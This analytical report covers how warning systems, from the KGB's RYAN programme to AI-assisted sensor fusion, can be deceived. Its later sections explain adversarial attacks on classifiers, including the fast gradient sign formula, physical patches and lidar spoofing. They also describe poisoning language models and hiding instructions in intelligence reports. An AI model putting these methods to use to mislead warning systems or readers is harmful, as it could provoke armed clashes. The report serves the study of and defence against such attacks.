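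### What the KGB did about deception

Soviet officers knew that signs could mislead them. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records five days of talks in East Berlin in August 1984. Markus Wolf ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, and his main visitor was Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. The archive's summary describes a new KGB system that would rely on "objective" indicators that were hard to manipulate. The note itself is vaguer. Shapkin drew attention to the problem of "not getting deceived" by the large number of things the enemy was doing. He may have meant deliberate tricks, harmless activity that looked sinister, or both.

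Shapkin's remedy was to include only indicators that were indispensable for a surprise missile attack. If an attack requires a step that the watcher would certainly see, the absence of that step rules out an attack, however many other signs a provoker has faked. But the watcher can be wrong about what is indispensable, as Eli Zeira was about Egypt's air campaign in 1973. The KGB does not seem to have followed its own advice. The catalogue the Stasi circulated three days after Wolf wrote his note still listed the parked cars and the early departures from dinner.

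As a second precaution, according to Wolf's note, operational units received assignments derived from the list of indicators rather than the list itself. This kept the list secret and avoided "boilerplate language" in their reports. An officer who knows which events Moscow is counting can write reports that fit, and a deceiver who obtains the list knows what to fake. The earlier instructions to London were already exposed because Oleg Gordievsky, an officer at the station there, was spying for Britain. There is no public evidence that Britain used what he knew to trigger or suppress an alarm.

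A third rule may have made deception easier. Other departments had to remove anything that could identify the source of raw intelligence before it reached the new RYAN unit in Moscow. This protected agents, but it also made it harder for the unit's analysts to see that two reports came from the same person, or that the person had a poor record.

### What the Americans were feeding them

The United States was deceiving Soviet intelligence in these years for other reasons. Its agencies ran double agents, whom the Soviets believed to be their own spies but who worked for the United States. To keep the deception going, the agencies had to supply documents that the Soviets would want. The Board quotes an FBI warning that these agencies had sometimes supplied material on military programmes and strategies which "could be interpreted to imply US capabilities and intentions to initiate a preemptive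 attack."

Nothing in the review suggests that the Americans wanted Moscow to expect an attack. They may have wanted only to keep an agent credible or make a weapon look impressive. But a KGB analyst would have seen the material as stolen secret documents, which were better evidence than parked cars, and it too would have suggested an attack. A state can therefore help convince an adversary that an attack is coming without intending to, especially if the people who run its double agents do not know what the other side fears. The review does not say how many such documents reached Moscow or whether anybody there read them as the FBI feared. The Board also learned of American strategic deception programmes at the time. It did not investigate them, but thought a review of them would help explain the war scare.

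The double agents could have helped the Americans see the problem. The questions a spy's handlers ask him reveal what they are worried about, and Soviet-bloc services had started asking about preparations for war. The Board found that nobody had connected this change to the American warning system's list of indicators.

American forces were also practising masking deception. In August and September 1981, according to Fischer, 83 American and allied warships passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain without the Soviet Union detecting them. They kept radio silence, jammed radars, transmitted false radar signals and evaded a satellite that the Soviet Union had launched to find them. The fleet attacked nobody, but once Soviet commanders discovered that it had got past them, they would have had less reason to trust an empty radar screen.

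Fischer suggests that RYAN may have been a response to a secret American programme of air and naval probes, meant to unsettle Moscow and find gaps in its defences. The first probes took place in February 1981, three months before Andropov announced RYAN. This timing is the main evidence for the connection, and the big naval exercise came too late to have been the cause.

### How the reports grew

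None of the officers in London who worked on RYAN's political reporting believed an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was wrong. The officers still sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. From early 1983 the station had to report every two weeks even if it had found nothing, and it got reminders when it missed a deadline.

In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked as strategically important, about a cruise-missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. The station had read about it in a British newspaper. That same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. A third report concerned a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

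KGB stations did not usually name their exact sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have known that a report came from the morning paper. Suppose a story about a missile exercise is twice as likely to appear before an attack as in a quiet week. If five stations send in the same story and an analyst treats them as five independent sources, he will calculate a likelihood ratio of 2⁵, or 32, which is more than Westmark needed to reach its threshold.

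Gordievsky called this a vicious circle, in which worried leaders asked for alarming reports and the reports made them more worried. Even accurate reports could have this effect, such as those of an exercise at Greenham Common or of people giving blood. The bias came from asking only for signs of war, so nobody had a reason to report signs of normal activity, such as most Whitehall officials going home at the usual time.

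A provoker could have started this process just by placing a few true stories in local newspapers, which KGB officers would then have reported as secret intelligence. An automated system that collects news articles could have the same weakness, even without careerist officers, if it counts every republication of a story as a new report.

Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, later dismissed RYAN as a kind of window dressing. He said it had been reduced to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. His account suggests the exaggeration did not last, or that readers in Moscow had learned to discount it.

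### Able Archer 83 and what Soviet leaders believed

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. This time they used a new message format, and the scenario moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. According to the review, some American units in Europe also practised handling nuclear weapons, and aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. An observer using the KGB's list would have seen several of its indicators at once.

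On 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. Gordievsky, who described the telegram, says there was no such alert. He says the message implied the countdown to a first strike might have begun. The Board reports that the Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions, put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet air units suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. By 11 November the alert seemed to be over.

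The American officers in charge did not raise their own alert level in response. The Board thought they had acted correctly but by instinct, since nobody had told them what the Soviet measures might mean. If they had raised it, Soviet observers would have seen a real American alert during the week they were looking for one.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The Board concluded that the fear was genuine. Its strongest argument is that many Soviet actions were secret, so they could not have served as propaganda. The navy quietly cut the time submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from four hours before 1980 to 20 minutes by the middle of the decade. In January 1983 the armed forces introduced a special alert condition for a surprise attack in progress. In March 1984 the Politburo decided not to lend army trucks for the harvest, for the first time since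 the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, reaches the opposite conclusion about November 1983, using political, military and intelligence archives from the Eastern bloc. He finds that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The East German papers partly support him. On the day the exercise began, a Stasi officer summarised a conversation in which the deputy head of the KGB said there were still no central decisions on the problem. The KGB did not set up its round-the-clock RYAN unit until July 1984, and the Stasi did not begin collecting in earnest until 1985.

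Soviet leaders' private statements were also milder than the cables. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one, but added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Fischer, whose 1997 monograph had called the war scare real, later wrote in Schaefer and colleagues that the stark tone of Gordievsky's cables had mesmerised most commentators, himself above all. He still thought the leaders were genuinely afraid.

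These accounts conflict less if we consider each Soviet fear separately. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders believed the United States wanted to be able to win a nuclear war, and fairly good evidence that they thought it might strike first in some future crisis. The evidence that they expected an attack in the second week of November 1983 is weak. Some Soviet air force commanders took precautions, but the Americans detected no large-scale preparations for war, though the Board doubted that they would necessarily have detected them. The claim that war was close also relies heavily on one defector, although other documents have since confirmed much of what he said about RYAN itself.

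It is also unclear what the Soviet Union would have done with an alarm. Fischer argues that RYAN only made sense as preparation for preemption. The KGB told its officers that warning would give the country time for "retaliatory measures", but a country can retaliate without days of warning. If the Soviet Union trusted the warning, it would try to destroy American missiles before launch, particularly the new ones in West Germany, which the KGB thought could arrive within four to six minutes. However, early warning would also have let the Soviet Union send its submarines to sea, disperse its bombers or move its leaders to shelters, all of which would have made a first strike less necessary.

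American analysts made a different mistake. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, they concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. They may have been right about imminence, but the Board objected that they ignored what would follow if they were wrong. It wanted analysts to give two numbers for each plausible explanation, the chance that it was true and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The threshold rule uses the same reasoning, which also applies to suspected deception. Taking a fake fear seriously would have led the United States to run a more cautious exercise, while dismissing a real one could have led to a nuclear war.

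### Raven Sentry

American intelligence officers in Afghanistan used a system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks. They began work on it in 2019, when troop withdrawals were leaving them with fewer sources on the ground. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff there, published an account of it in 2024. Unlike VRYAN, the system estimated when and where an attack was likely. It learned from records of earlier attacks, including some against Soviet forces in the 1980s, and combined them with weather reports, news, social media and commercial satellite images. Attacks were more likely in mild, dry weather and on dark nights.

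By October 2020 the team put the system's accuracy at about 70 per cent, similar to that of human analysts, but the software was much faster. The Taliban attacked so often that the team could soon compare the system's forecasts with events. The accuracy figure is the team's own, though, and it could mean that 70 per cent of warnings came true or that the system caught 70 per cent of attacks.

Suppose a warning system caught 70 per cent of attacks and gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. In a town that insurgents attack one week in five, 64 per cent of its alarms would be correct. On a border where the chance of invasion is 0.1 per cent a week, fewer than 1 per cent would be. Success at predicting frequent small attacks is therefore weak evidence that a similar system could predict a war between states. There would also be far fewer such wars to train it on.

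There is no public evidence that the Taliban knew about Raven Sentry or changed their behaviour to defeat it. They had little time to do so before the project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021. They could not have faked the weather or the moon, but they could have started attacking on bright nights. The system's accuracy figure from 2020 does not show how well it would have handled attempts to deceive it. Spahr expected future opponents to learn how to trick such systems and corrupt the data they use.

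### Forecasts of the 2022 invasion

Some companies say their software has already predicted a war between states. The best-known claim comes from Rhombus Power, a Californian company, which says it forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty.

Even if the claim is accurate, one correct forecast is limited evidence. A sceptic might have put the chance of invasion at 20 per cent, a quarter of the company's figure, so the invasion favours the company by a likelihood ratio of 4. That is some evidence, but companies whose programs missed the invasion had no reason to advertise it. To judge the software, a buyer would need all its forecasts, including those for places where nothing happened. Its forecast for April 2021 would be especially useful, because Russia massed troops near Ukraine that spring and then withdrew many of them. If the program gave 80 per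 cent then too, it may simply have been counting troops.

The claim also does not show how well the software would work against deception, since Russia did little to hide its forces before the invasion. In 2025 work for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no system could reliably forecast flashpoints, and a vendor's account of one success would not overturn that conclusion.

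American plans from September 2026 would bring AI into missile and space warning, which is closer to launch detection than to the slower assessments that RYAN and Raven Sentry made. A provoker would have to fool a few well-guarded sensors, which is harder than placing a story in a newspaper. But the people on duty would have only minutes to find the mistake, while the sceptics at the KGB's London station had years and their complaints did not stop the reports.

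### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, though nobody had set out to deceive it, and the mistake nearly led to an armed boarding. CNN reported the incident, citing unnamed sources.

The failure came at the second link in Mahnken's chain of warning, interpretation. The ship was real and somebody had collected information about it, but the interpretation was wrong, and the people who received it were nearly ready to use force. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may also have had other grounds for suspicion, which the chatbot's answer seemed to confirm.

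If an accidental error could take a boarding party this far, an opponent who caused the same error on purpose might get the same result without controlling the whole chain. A third state that wanted a clash at sea could try to plant false information about a ship's cargo in whatever material the chatbot read. It would still have to choose a ship that somebody was willing to stop and hope that nobody checked the chatbot's answer against another source.

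The incident is weaker evidence about a first strike. The chatbot was identifying a cargo, not judging whether an attack was imminent. Officers will probably order a boarding on less evidence than they would need for an air strike, since boarding a ship is a way to find out what it carries. But whatever the boarding party found, China would have seen armed men on one of its ships, and its warning system would have been right to report that.

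A single near miss also doesn't establish the chatbot's error rate, because nobody has published how many cargoes it identified correctly. Whether the outcome is reassuring depends on why the boarding did not happen. A routine check that caught this mistake might also catch a planted one, but if somebody just happened to have doubts that day, the next crew might board.

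## Experiments on fooling sensors and the software that combines them

A deceiver's chance of success depends partly on how the target's software interprets photographs, radar returns and intercepted speech. Researchers have spent more than a decade attacking such programs, especially image classifiers and the perception software of self-driving cars. No published experiment appears to have attacked a working military warning system. Many of the experiments try to hide an object from a program, so they are more informative about masking deception than about provoking deception.

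### How a small change flips a classifier

A computer stores a black-and-white photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the photograph as, say, a missile launcher. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it.

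Suppose the photograph has a million pixels, every weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001, and the total for a real launcher is 50. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one brightness level and lightens the others by one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 100, to −50, and the program no longer reports a launcher. A person would see no difference, because brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.1.

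Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are far more complicated, but for small changes to any one image they behave roughly like this simple classifier. An attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the network's error. The fast gradient sign method, published by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2014, then alters the image like this:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

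Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L measures the network's error. The gradient of that error with respect to the image is ∇ₓL, and "sign" keeps only whether it is positive or negative at each pixel. The number ε limits how much any pixel's value may change. A provoker would replace y with a false label, such as "launcher", and subtract the change instead of adding it, to make the network more confident in that label.

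An attacker does not need an exact copy of a network to fool it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much inside knowledge helps. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten categories with 73 per cent accuracy. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data built a substitute network, altered images to fool it, and used the same images on the real network, cutting its accuracy to 18 per cent.

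Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that keeping a classifier's design secret may be weak protection if an opponent can guess what it was trained to do. However, the result comes from one simple network and images 32 pixels wide, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the test on its own models.

### From altered files to altered objects

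A digital attack of this kind changes the image file, so the attacker has to break into the network that carries it. A physical attack changes the scene, and an untouched camera then records the change. Attackers usually print or paint a patch. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, write the resulting image as:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern on the patch, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the picture. It also has to work from distances and angles the attacker does not control, so the attacker usually tests it on many simulated views before printing it.

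In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues placed printed patches on or near cars and reported that these significantly reduced a detector's performance on overhead images. They also identified lighting, weather, seasons and distance as factors that make satellites harder to fool than a street camera. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues put the pattern around the target rather than on it, because aerial detectors rely heavily on context. They reported that the attack worked well and transferred between detectors.

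A human analyst who looked at such an image would probably notice a strange pattern around an aircraft. The attack works only if the software discards the image before anyone sees it, which is likely when analysts can check only a small share of the images that arrive.

Researchers have not yet closed the gap between digital and physical attacks. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls physical attacks on aerial imagery relatively underexplored, because most studies have used ground-level cameras. *ColorFD* (2026) describes balancing effectiveness with physical feasibility as a primary challenge.

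### Why the RAND study was cautious

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack outdoors by driving a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it, with and without printed patches, from up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

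Distance makes it very hard to fool a satellite. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, about the sharpest that commercial satellites offer, a car takes up roughly 15 pixels by 6, and a patch on its roof would cover only a few dozen. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need a patch the size of a football field, which could be practical for a depot but not for a brigade on the move.

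They add that a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would still let the software identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, since video has about 30 frames a second. That assumes the patch's failures are independent from one frame to the next. Successive frames look nearly the same, so the failures would probably cluster, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

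Simpler tricks often worked at least as well. The RAND team tested software that identifies speakers from recordings of Mandarin, which was right 82 per cent of the time on clean audio. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent under an adversarial attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent at a reduced sampling rate. This comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software. Against that software, it made a recording of "we plan on retreating" come out as "continue forward". But the attack had to reach the software as a digital file, and when the team sent recordings over a radio, static made even the unaltered ones impossible to transcribe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer audio attacks work over the air in quiet laboratories.

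The team got a similar result with radar. They added small simulated metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots on radar images, to vehicles. A standard detection score fell from 57 to 32 per cent, but returned to 56 per cent after they retrained the model on images with reflectors. They concluded that reflectors were a poor way to hide something, partly because bright spots attract attention.

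That objection would not apply to deception meant to provoke, because a provoker wants attention. The RAND study covers only attempts to hide and leaves decoys to future work, but one of its results is still relevant to a provoker. Reflectors scattered at random across the scene left the score at 57 per cent. False detections normally lower such a score, so the model probably did not mistake many of the reflectors for vehicles, and a convincing fake vehicle would need more than a bright spot.

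The study also leaves out digital attacks, because an intruder who has reached the military network could do more destructive things. But a provoker might avoid destroying the system, because that would reveal the intrusion, and the provoker needs the alarm to work and its owners to trust it.

The academic papers and the RAND study conflict less than they seem to. Academic researchers mostly asked whether a pattern could fool a detector, while Zhang and colleagues, in the RAND study, asked whether an army would find such an attack worth the effort. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the reported successes had been cherry-picked. Their strongest reason for optimism was that a patch designed to fool a camera has no effect on a radar or a radio receiver, so an opponent would have to fool all three.

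### Three ways to combine sensors

Research on self-driving cars has tested that assumption. Many of these cars combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to nearby objects and records them as a cloud of points. The data can be combined at different stages. Data-level fusion uses data from one sensor to enrich data from the other before the software looks for objects. Feature-level fusion converts each sensor's data into an intermediate description, and a neural network combines the descriptions. Decision-level fusion analyzes each sensor's data separately, then reconciles the results by a rule.

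With decision-level fusion, the rule for combining the sensors' reports determines whether it is easier to hide a real vehicle or create a false one. Choosing the rule involves the same trade-off as setting a threshold. Suppose an opponent has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others. If two sensors must both report a vehicle before the system does, the opponent can hide a real one by fooling either sensor, which succeeds 51 per cent of the time, but must fool both to create a false one, which succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If one report is enough, the figures swap. With three sensors and a majority vote, both kinds of deception succeed about 22 per cent of the time.

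Real attacks on different sensors may not be independent. In 2021, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects whose shapes misled a camera and a lidar at the same time. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, this was the first physical attack to fool both, and the objects evaded every fusion-based detector the team tested. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the lidar, by feeding it false laser returns. Their attack defeated all eight perception algorithms they tried, including some that combined lidar and camera data.

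The 2022 attack exploited the fact that a single camera shows an object's direction but is poor at measuring its distance. If false lidar points lie along the line of sight to a real car, the camera image appears to corroborate them. However, the image provides almost no evidence about the car's distance, which is what the attacker falsified.

Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera and left the lidar data unaltered, although lidar contributes more to detecting objects in three dimensions. They tested six fusion models and one camera-only model on recorded driving scenes. They simulated a patch on the road to hide nearby objects in one attack, and attached the patch to a single target in the other.

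| Model | Detection accuracy, before and after a patch on the road | Confidence in the target, before and after a patch on it |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
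| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

A patch on the target worked against every model. Average confidence across the six fusion models fell by 79 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the camera-only model, so accurate lidar data gave little protection. The patch on the road worked against only two models, which suggests that vulnerability depends heavily on how a model combines camera and lidar data.

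Cheng and colleagues also photographed real people with a printed patch and substituted the photographs into 30 recorded frames. Detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The patch was physical, but they did not run the test on a moving car. They also studied only data-level and feature-level fusion, so their results do not show that a system that makes a separate decision for each sensor would fail in the same way.

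In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, published from 2019 to 2025, and found large gaps in the research. Only seven covered attacks on sensor fusion, and only a few of those involved coordinated attacks on several sensors. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Researchers who had defeated one sensor often recommended adding others as a defence, without testing whether that would help.

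Khan and colleagues then simulated a coordinated attack of their own. They pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded street scenes and added clusters of lidar points at the same positions. They report that this can make the detector report nonexistent pedestrians with high confidence. But a detector ought to report a pedestrian when both inputs contain a realistic one, so the result is little evidence of a flaw in the fusion. Producing those inputs in a real street is the hard part, and the simulation left out the camera's infrared filter, the weakening of a laser over distance and the precise timing that false lidar returns require.

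Attacks are also spreading to models that read text. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a 2026 attack by Iranmanesh and colleagues that used text in a scene to mislead a simulated household robot's vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. An opponent could similarly hide instructions in an intelligence report.

### From road vehicles to intelligence

Some of these results probably apply to intelligence fusion. A network that learns how to combine its sources may give a weak source more influence than its owners realise. Westmark could test its warning software much as Cheng and colleagues tested theirs, by changing one source, holding the others fixed and recording how much the score changes. If false social-media posts alone can raise the score from 30 to 70 per cent, genuine satellite images give little protection.

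The false lidar points also closely resemble the river story. Photographs can confirm that Eastmark has two brigades at the river, but not that they will cross on Thursday. If a forged order supplies the date, fusion software may treat the photographs as confirming the whole story. An analyst should ask which part of a claim each source could have contradicted.

Fusion can also fail without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Intelligence software could make a similar mistake if it started a new file whenever an analyst relabelled a unit. An opponent that kept renaming its brigades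 might then conceal a gradual build-up without hiding any vehicles.

The numbers from these experiments do not apply to AI that judges whether an attack is imminent. A car's sensors measure the same object at the same moment, so Khan and colleagues assume that an attacker has to synchronise the false signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, from 10 to 100 metres away. Intelligence reports arrive hours or weeks apart and often disagree for innocent reasons, which makes inconsistent fakes easier to overlook. But a government often has time to check a report by sending another drone, whereas a car has to brake within seconds.

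Researchers can also download the models they attack and try thousands of patterns, while a foreign service attacking a secret warning system might get one attempt and learn the result only from the other side's behaviour. A car's designers can check whether a pedestrian was really there, but real attacks are too rare to give a warning system's designers many examples to check. A success rate measured on road scenes is therefore not an estimate of the chance of fooling a warning system.

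### False inputs in the field

There is better evidence that opponents can put false information where a warning system might collect it. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System, which does not authenticate the messages. In June 2021, the system showed two NATO warships, the British HMS Defender and the Dutch HNLMS Evertsen, leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both still in port. A few days later, Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots.

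Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for about a hundred warships from more than a dozen countries. Nobody has publicly established who created them. A warning program that collected the tracks would have had a specific and alarming indicator that was easy to obtain. However, Russia also had radars, and there is no evidence that the tracks influenced its assessment.

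Fabricated imagery has so far mostly targeted the public. In November 2014, Russian state television broadcast a supposed satellite image of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Amateur investigators soon found that its background came from older commercial imagery. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-generated pictures of shot-down Israeli F-35s spread online. Geographers led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington had shown in 2021 that software could redraw a satellite image of a Tacoma neighbourhood with features from Seattle or Beijing.

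A fake satellite image is less dangerous to a government that receives pictures directly from its own satellites. It would more easily mislead a program that collects images from the internet, or a smaller state that relies on others for its pictures.

Physical decoys avoid that problem because even the government's own sensors record them. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones into Ukraine alongside armed ones. These decoys carry lenses that imitate an armed drone's radar signature. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of some swarms, so an air-defence commander who sees 200 drones on radar might be facing only 100 armed ones. The decoys seem mainly intended to use up Ukraine's interceptors, but they also make the attack look larger than it is.

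Maurin also describes a fake radio call he made near Pokrovsk in January 2025. He pretended to be in a trench and asked for help, knowing Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers coming out to search the trench, and the Ukrainians learned from this who held it. A false signal could probe a warning threshold in the same way. Maurin now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in their success, but he acknowledges that the reaction he observed was human and that the effect on automated classifiers is only a proposal.

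### What armed forces write about deceiving AI

Military writers in several countries regard an opponent's AI as a target for deception. The article most relevant to attack warning is Jacob Simpson's *Operations in deception* (2020), published by The Forge, an Australian defence website. In Simpson's hypothetical scenario, Australia learns that an enemy's warning software counts Australia's daily transport flights and treats a sudden rise as a sign of attack. Australia could then keep the flights just below the level that triggers an alarm. If the software kept learning from new data, Australia could instead condition it by increasing activity gradually until the software treated the higher level as normal.

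Simpson also suggests exploiting the shortage of data from real wars. An enemy would have to train its software partly on simulations that reflected its beliefs about Australia, so deceiving its analysts in peacetime would corrupt the training data without any hacking. He expects the advantage to fade once the software has been trained on how Australia really fights, so the deception would matter most in the first days of a war, the period a warning system is meant to predict.

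His ultimate aim is to make the enemy stop trusting its AI. That would help a masker, because the enemy would ignore the alarm, but not a provoker, who needs the alarm to persuade somebody.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military newspaper, that proposed attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. The proposed methods included false sensor signatures, corrupted training examples and floods of electronic noise. Another Chinese article, from April, warned that Chinese commanders could become too dependent on AI and recommended training them to overrule bad advice.

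Defense One also describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which one side used decoy guns and imitation troop signatures to trick its opponent's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. The opponent fired at the decoys, revealed its own positions and lost more than half of its firing units. This explanation of the result came from the winning commander, and exercises can be arranged to teach a lesson, but the account still shows what the Chinese army wants its officers to practise.

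The American example is more traditional. Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, advises army units to build fake command posts with broken antennas, imitation generators and real radio transmissions, and to keep the real post quiet. Dolan, an army intelligence trainer, wants to mislead human analysts and does not discuss AI, but one of his points applies to any checking system. If the unit shoots down the drones inspecting the fake post, the enemy may take the strong defence as proof that the post is real and fire without confirmation. Westmark could make the same mistake if Eastmark shot down the drone sent to inspect the pontoons.

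These writers want an enemy to waste ammunition, miss an attack or lose trust in its computers, mostly once a war has begun. None recommends tricking a rival into a preemptive strike. States might keep plans for provocation secret, so the absence of such plans from public writing is only weak evidence that none exist. But that absence fits the historical record, which contains many more masking deceptions than provoking ones.

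The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability but makes the consequences of interference worse. It adds that complex systems can make foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. It recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems, though this helps only if one opponent cannot interfere with all the new sources.

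### Whether AI favours the hider or the finder

American military planners have predicted since the 1990s that better sensors would let them find almost anything that moved on a battlefield. The argument that finders have the advantage is that every real army gives off heat, reflects radar, uses radios and burns fuel. A hider has to suppress or imitate all of these at once, while AI lets the finder search far more data for a single inconsistency. The RAND experiments support this view for patches. A defender who discovers a patch can also retrain the software, which might make the patch useless within days.

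In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that AI may help the side hiding its forces more than the side looking for them. A state can use its detailed knowledge of its own forces to train software that designs realistic decoys and false signals, while its adversary has to work from incomplete and possibly faked data. They also argue that the algorithms that combine sensor data rely on approximations, which a deceiver could exploit. They imagine "fog of war machines" that plan deceptions automatically, including scenes so confusing that neither people nor software could interpret them.

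They wrote before today's language models and image generators, which have made convincing fakes much easier to produce. That supports part of their prediction. But the same advances have also made it easier to compare thousands of reports, and nobody has published a test of a deception planner against a fusion system under realistic conditions, so their argument about fusion algorithms remains a plausible theory.

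Russia's build-up in 2022 and Ukraine's attack at Kursk in 2024 suggest that sensors are better at locating an army than at revealing what it will do. A government may therefore know where every brigade is and still be deceived about when an attack will come.

The hider's advantage also depends on who is doing the deceiving. Eastmark knows what radio traffic a corps headquarters of its own produces because it operates several. A third state that wants to fake an Eastmark attack has to learn this from outside, with the same incomplete data as Westmark. It may copy the traffic well enough to fool a program but miss details that an experienced analyst would expect. Geist and Blumenthal's argument therefore applies best to a state hiding or exaggerating its own preparations, and less well to an outsider trying to start a war between two others.

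Even a failed deception could make a crisis more dangerous. Geist and Blumenthal expect governments to feel less secure and keep more forces ready when they know they might be deceived. If Westmark discovered one fake headquarters, it might doubt every reassuring picture of Eastmark's barracks and go on alert, which could start the kind of spiral that Schelling described.

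## Experiments on corrupting language models that read intelligence

Much of a warning analyst's material is text, such as intercepted orders, agents' reports, newspaper stories and social-media posts. Language models can process such text in bulk, and the US Department of Defense has adopted them quickly. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, American commanders used the language model Claude, through a data platform called the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In May 2026 the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Choosing targets differs from judging whether an attack is imminent, but both involve software that reads large numbers of reports.

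A developer first trains a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, by adjusting the model until it predicts the next word well. A second stage, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training text doesn't cover last night's events, so designers usually add retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

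Data poisoning means planting false material in the data a model learns from or later retrieves. An opponent can also try to write text that the model will treat as an instruction from its user.

A false claim can change an assessment of whether an attack is imminent only if it arrives before the decision is made, is specific about time and place, and remains credible when compared with classified sources. Researchers have rarely tested all three conditions together. They have mostly tested whether a model will repeat a false answer to a general question.

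### Poisoned training data

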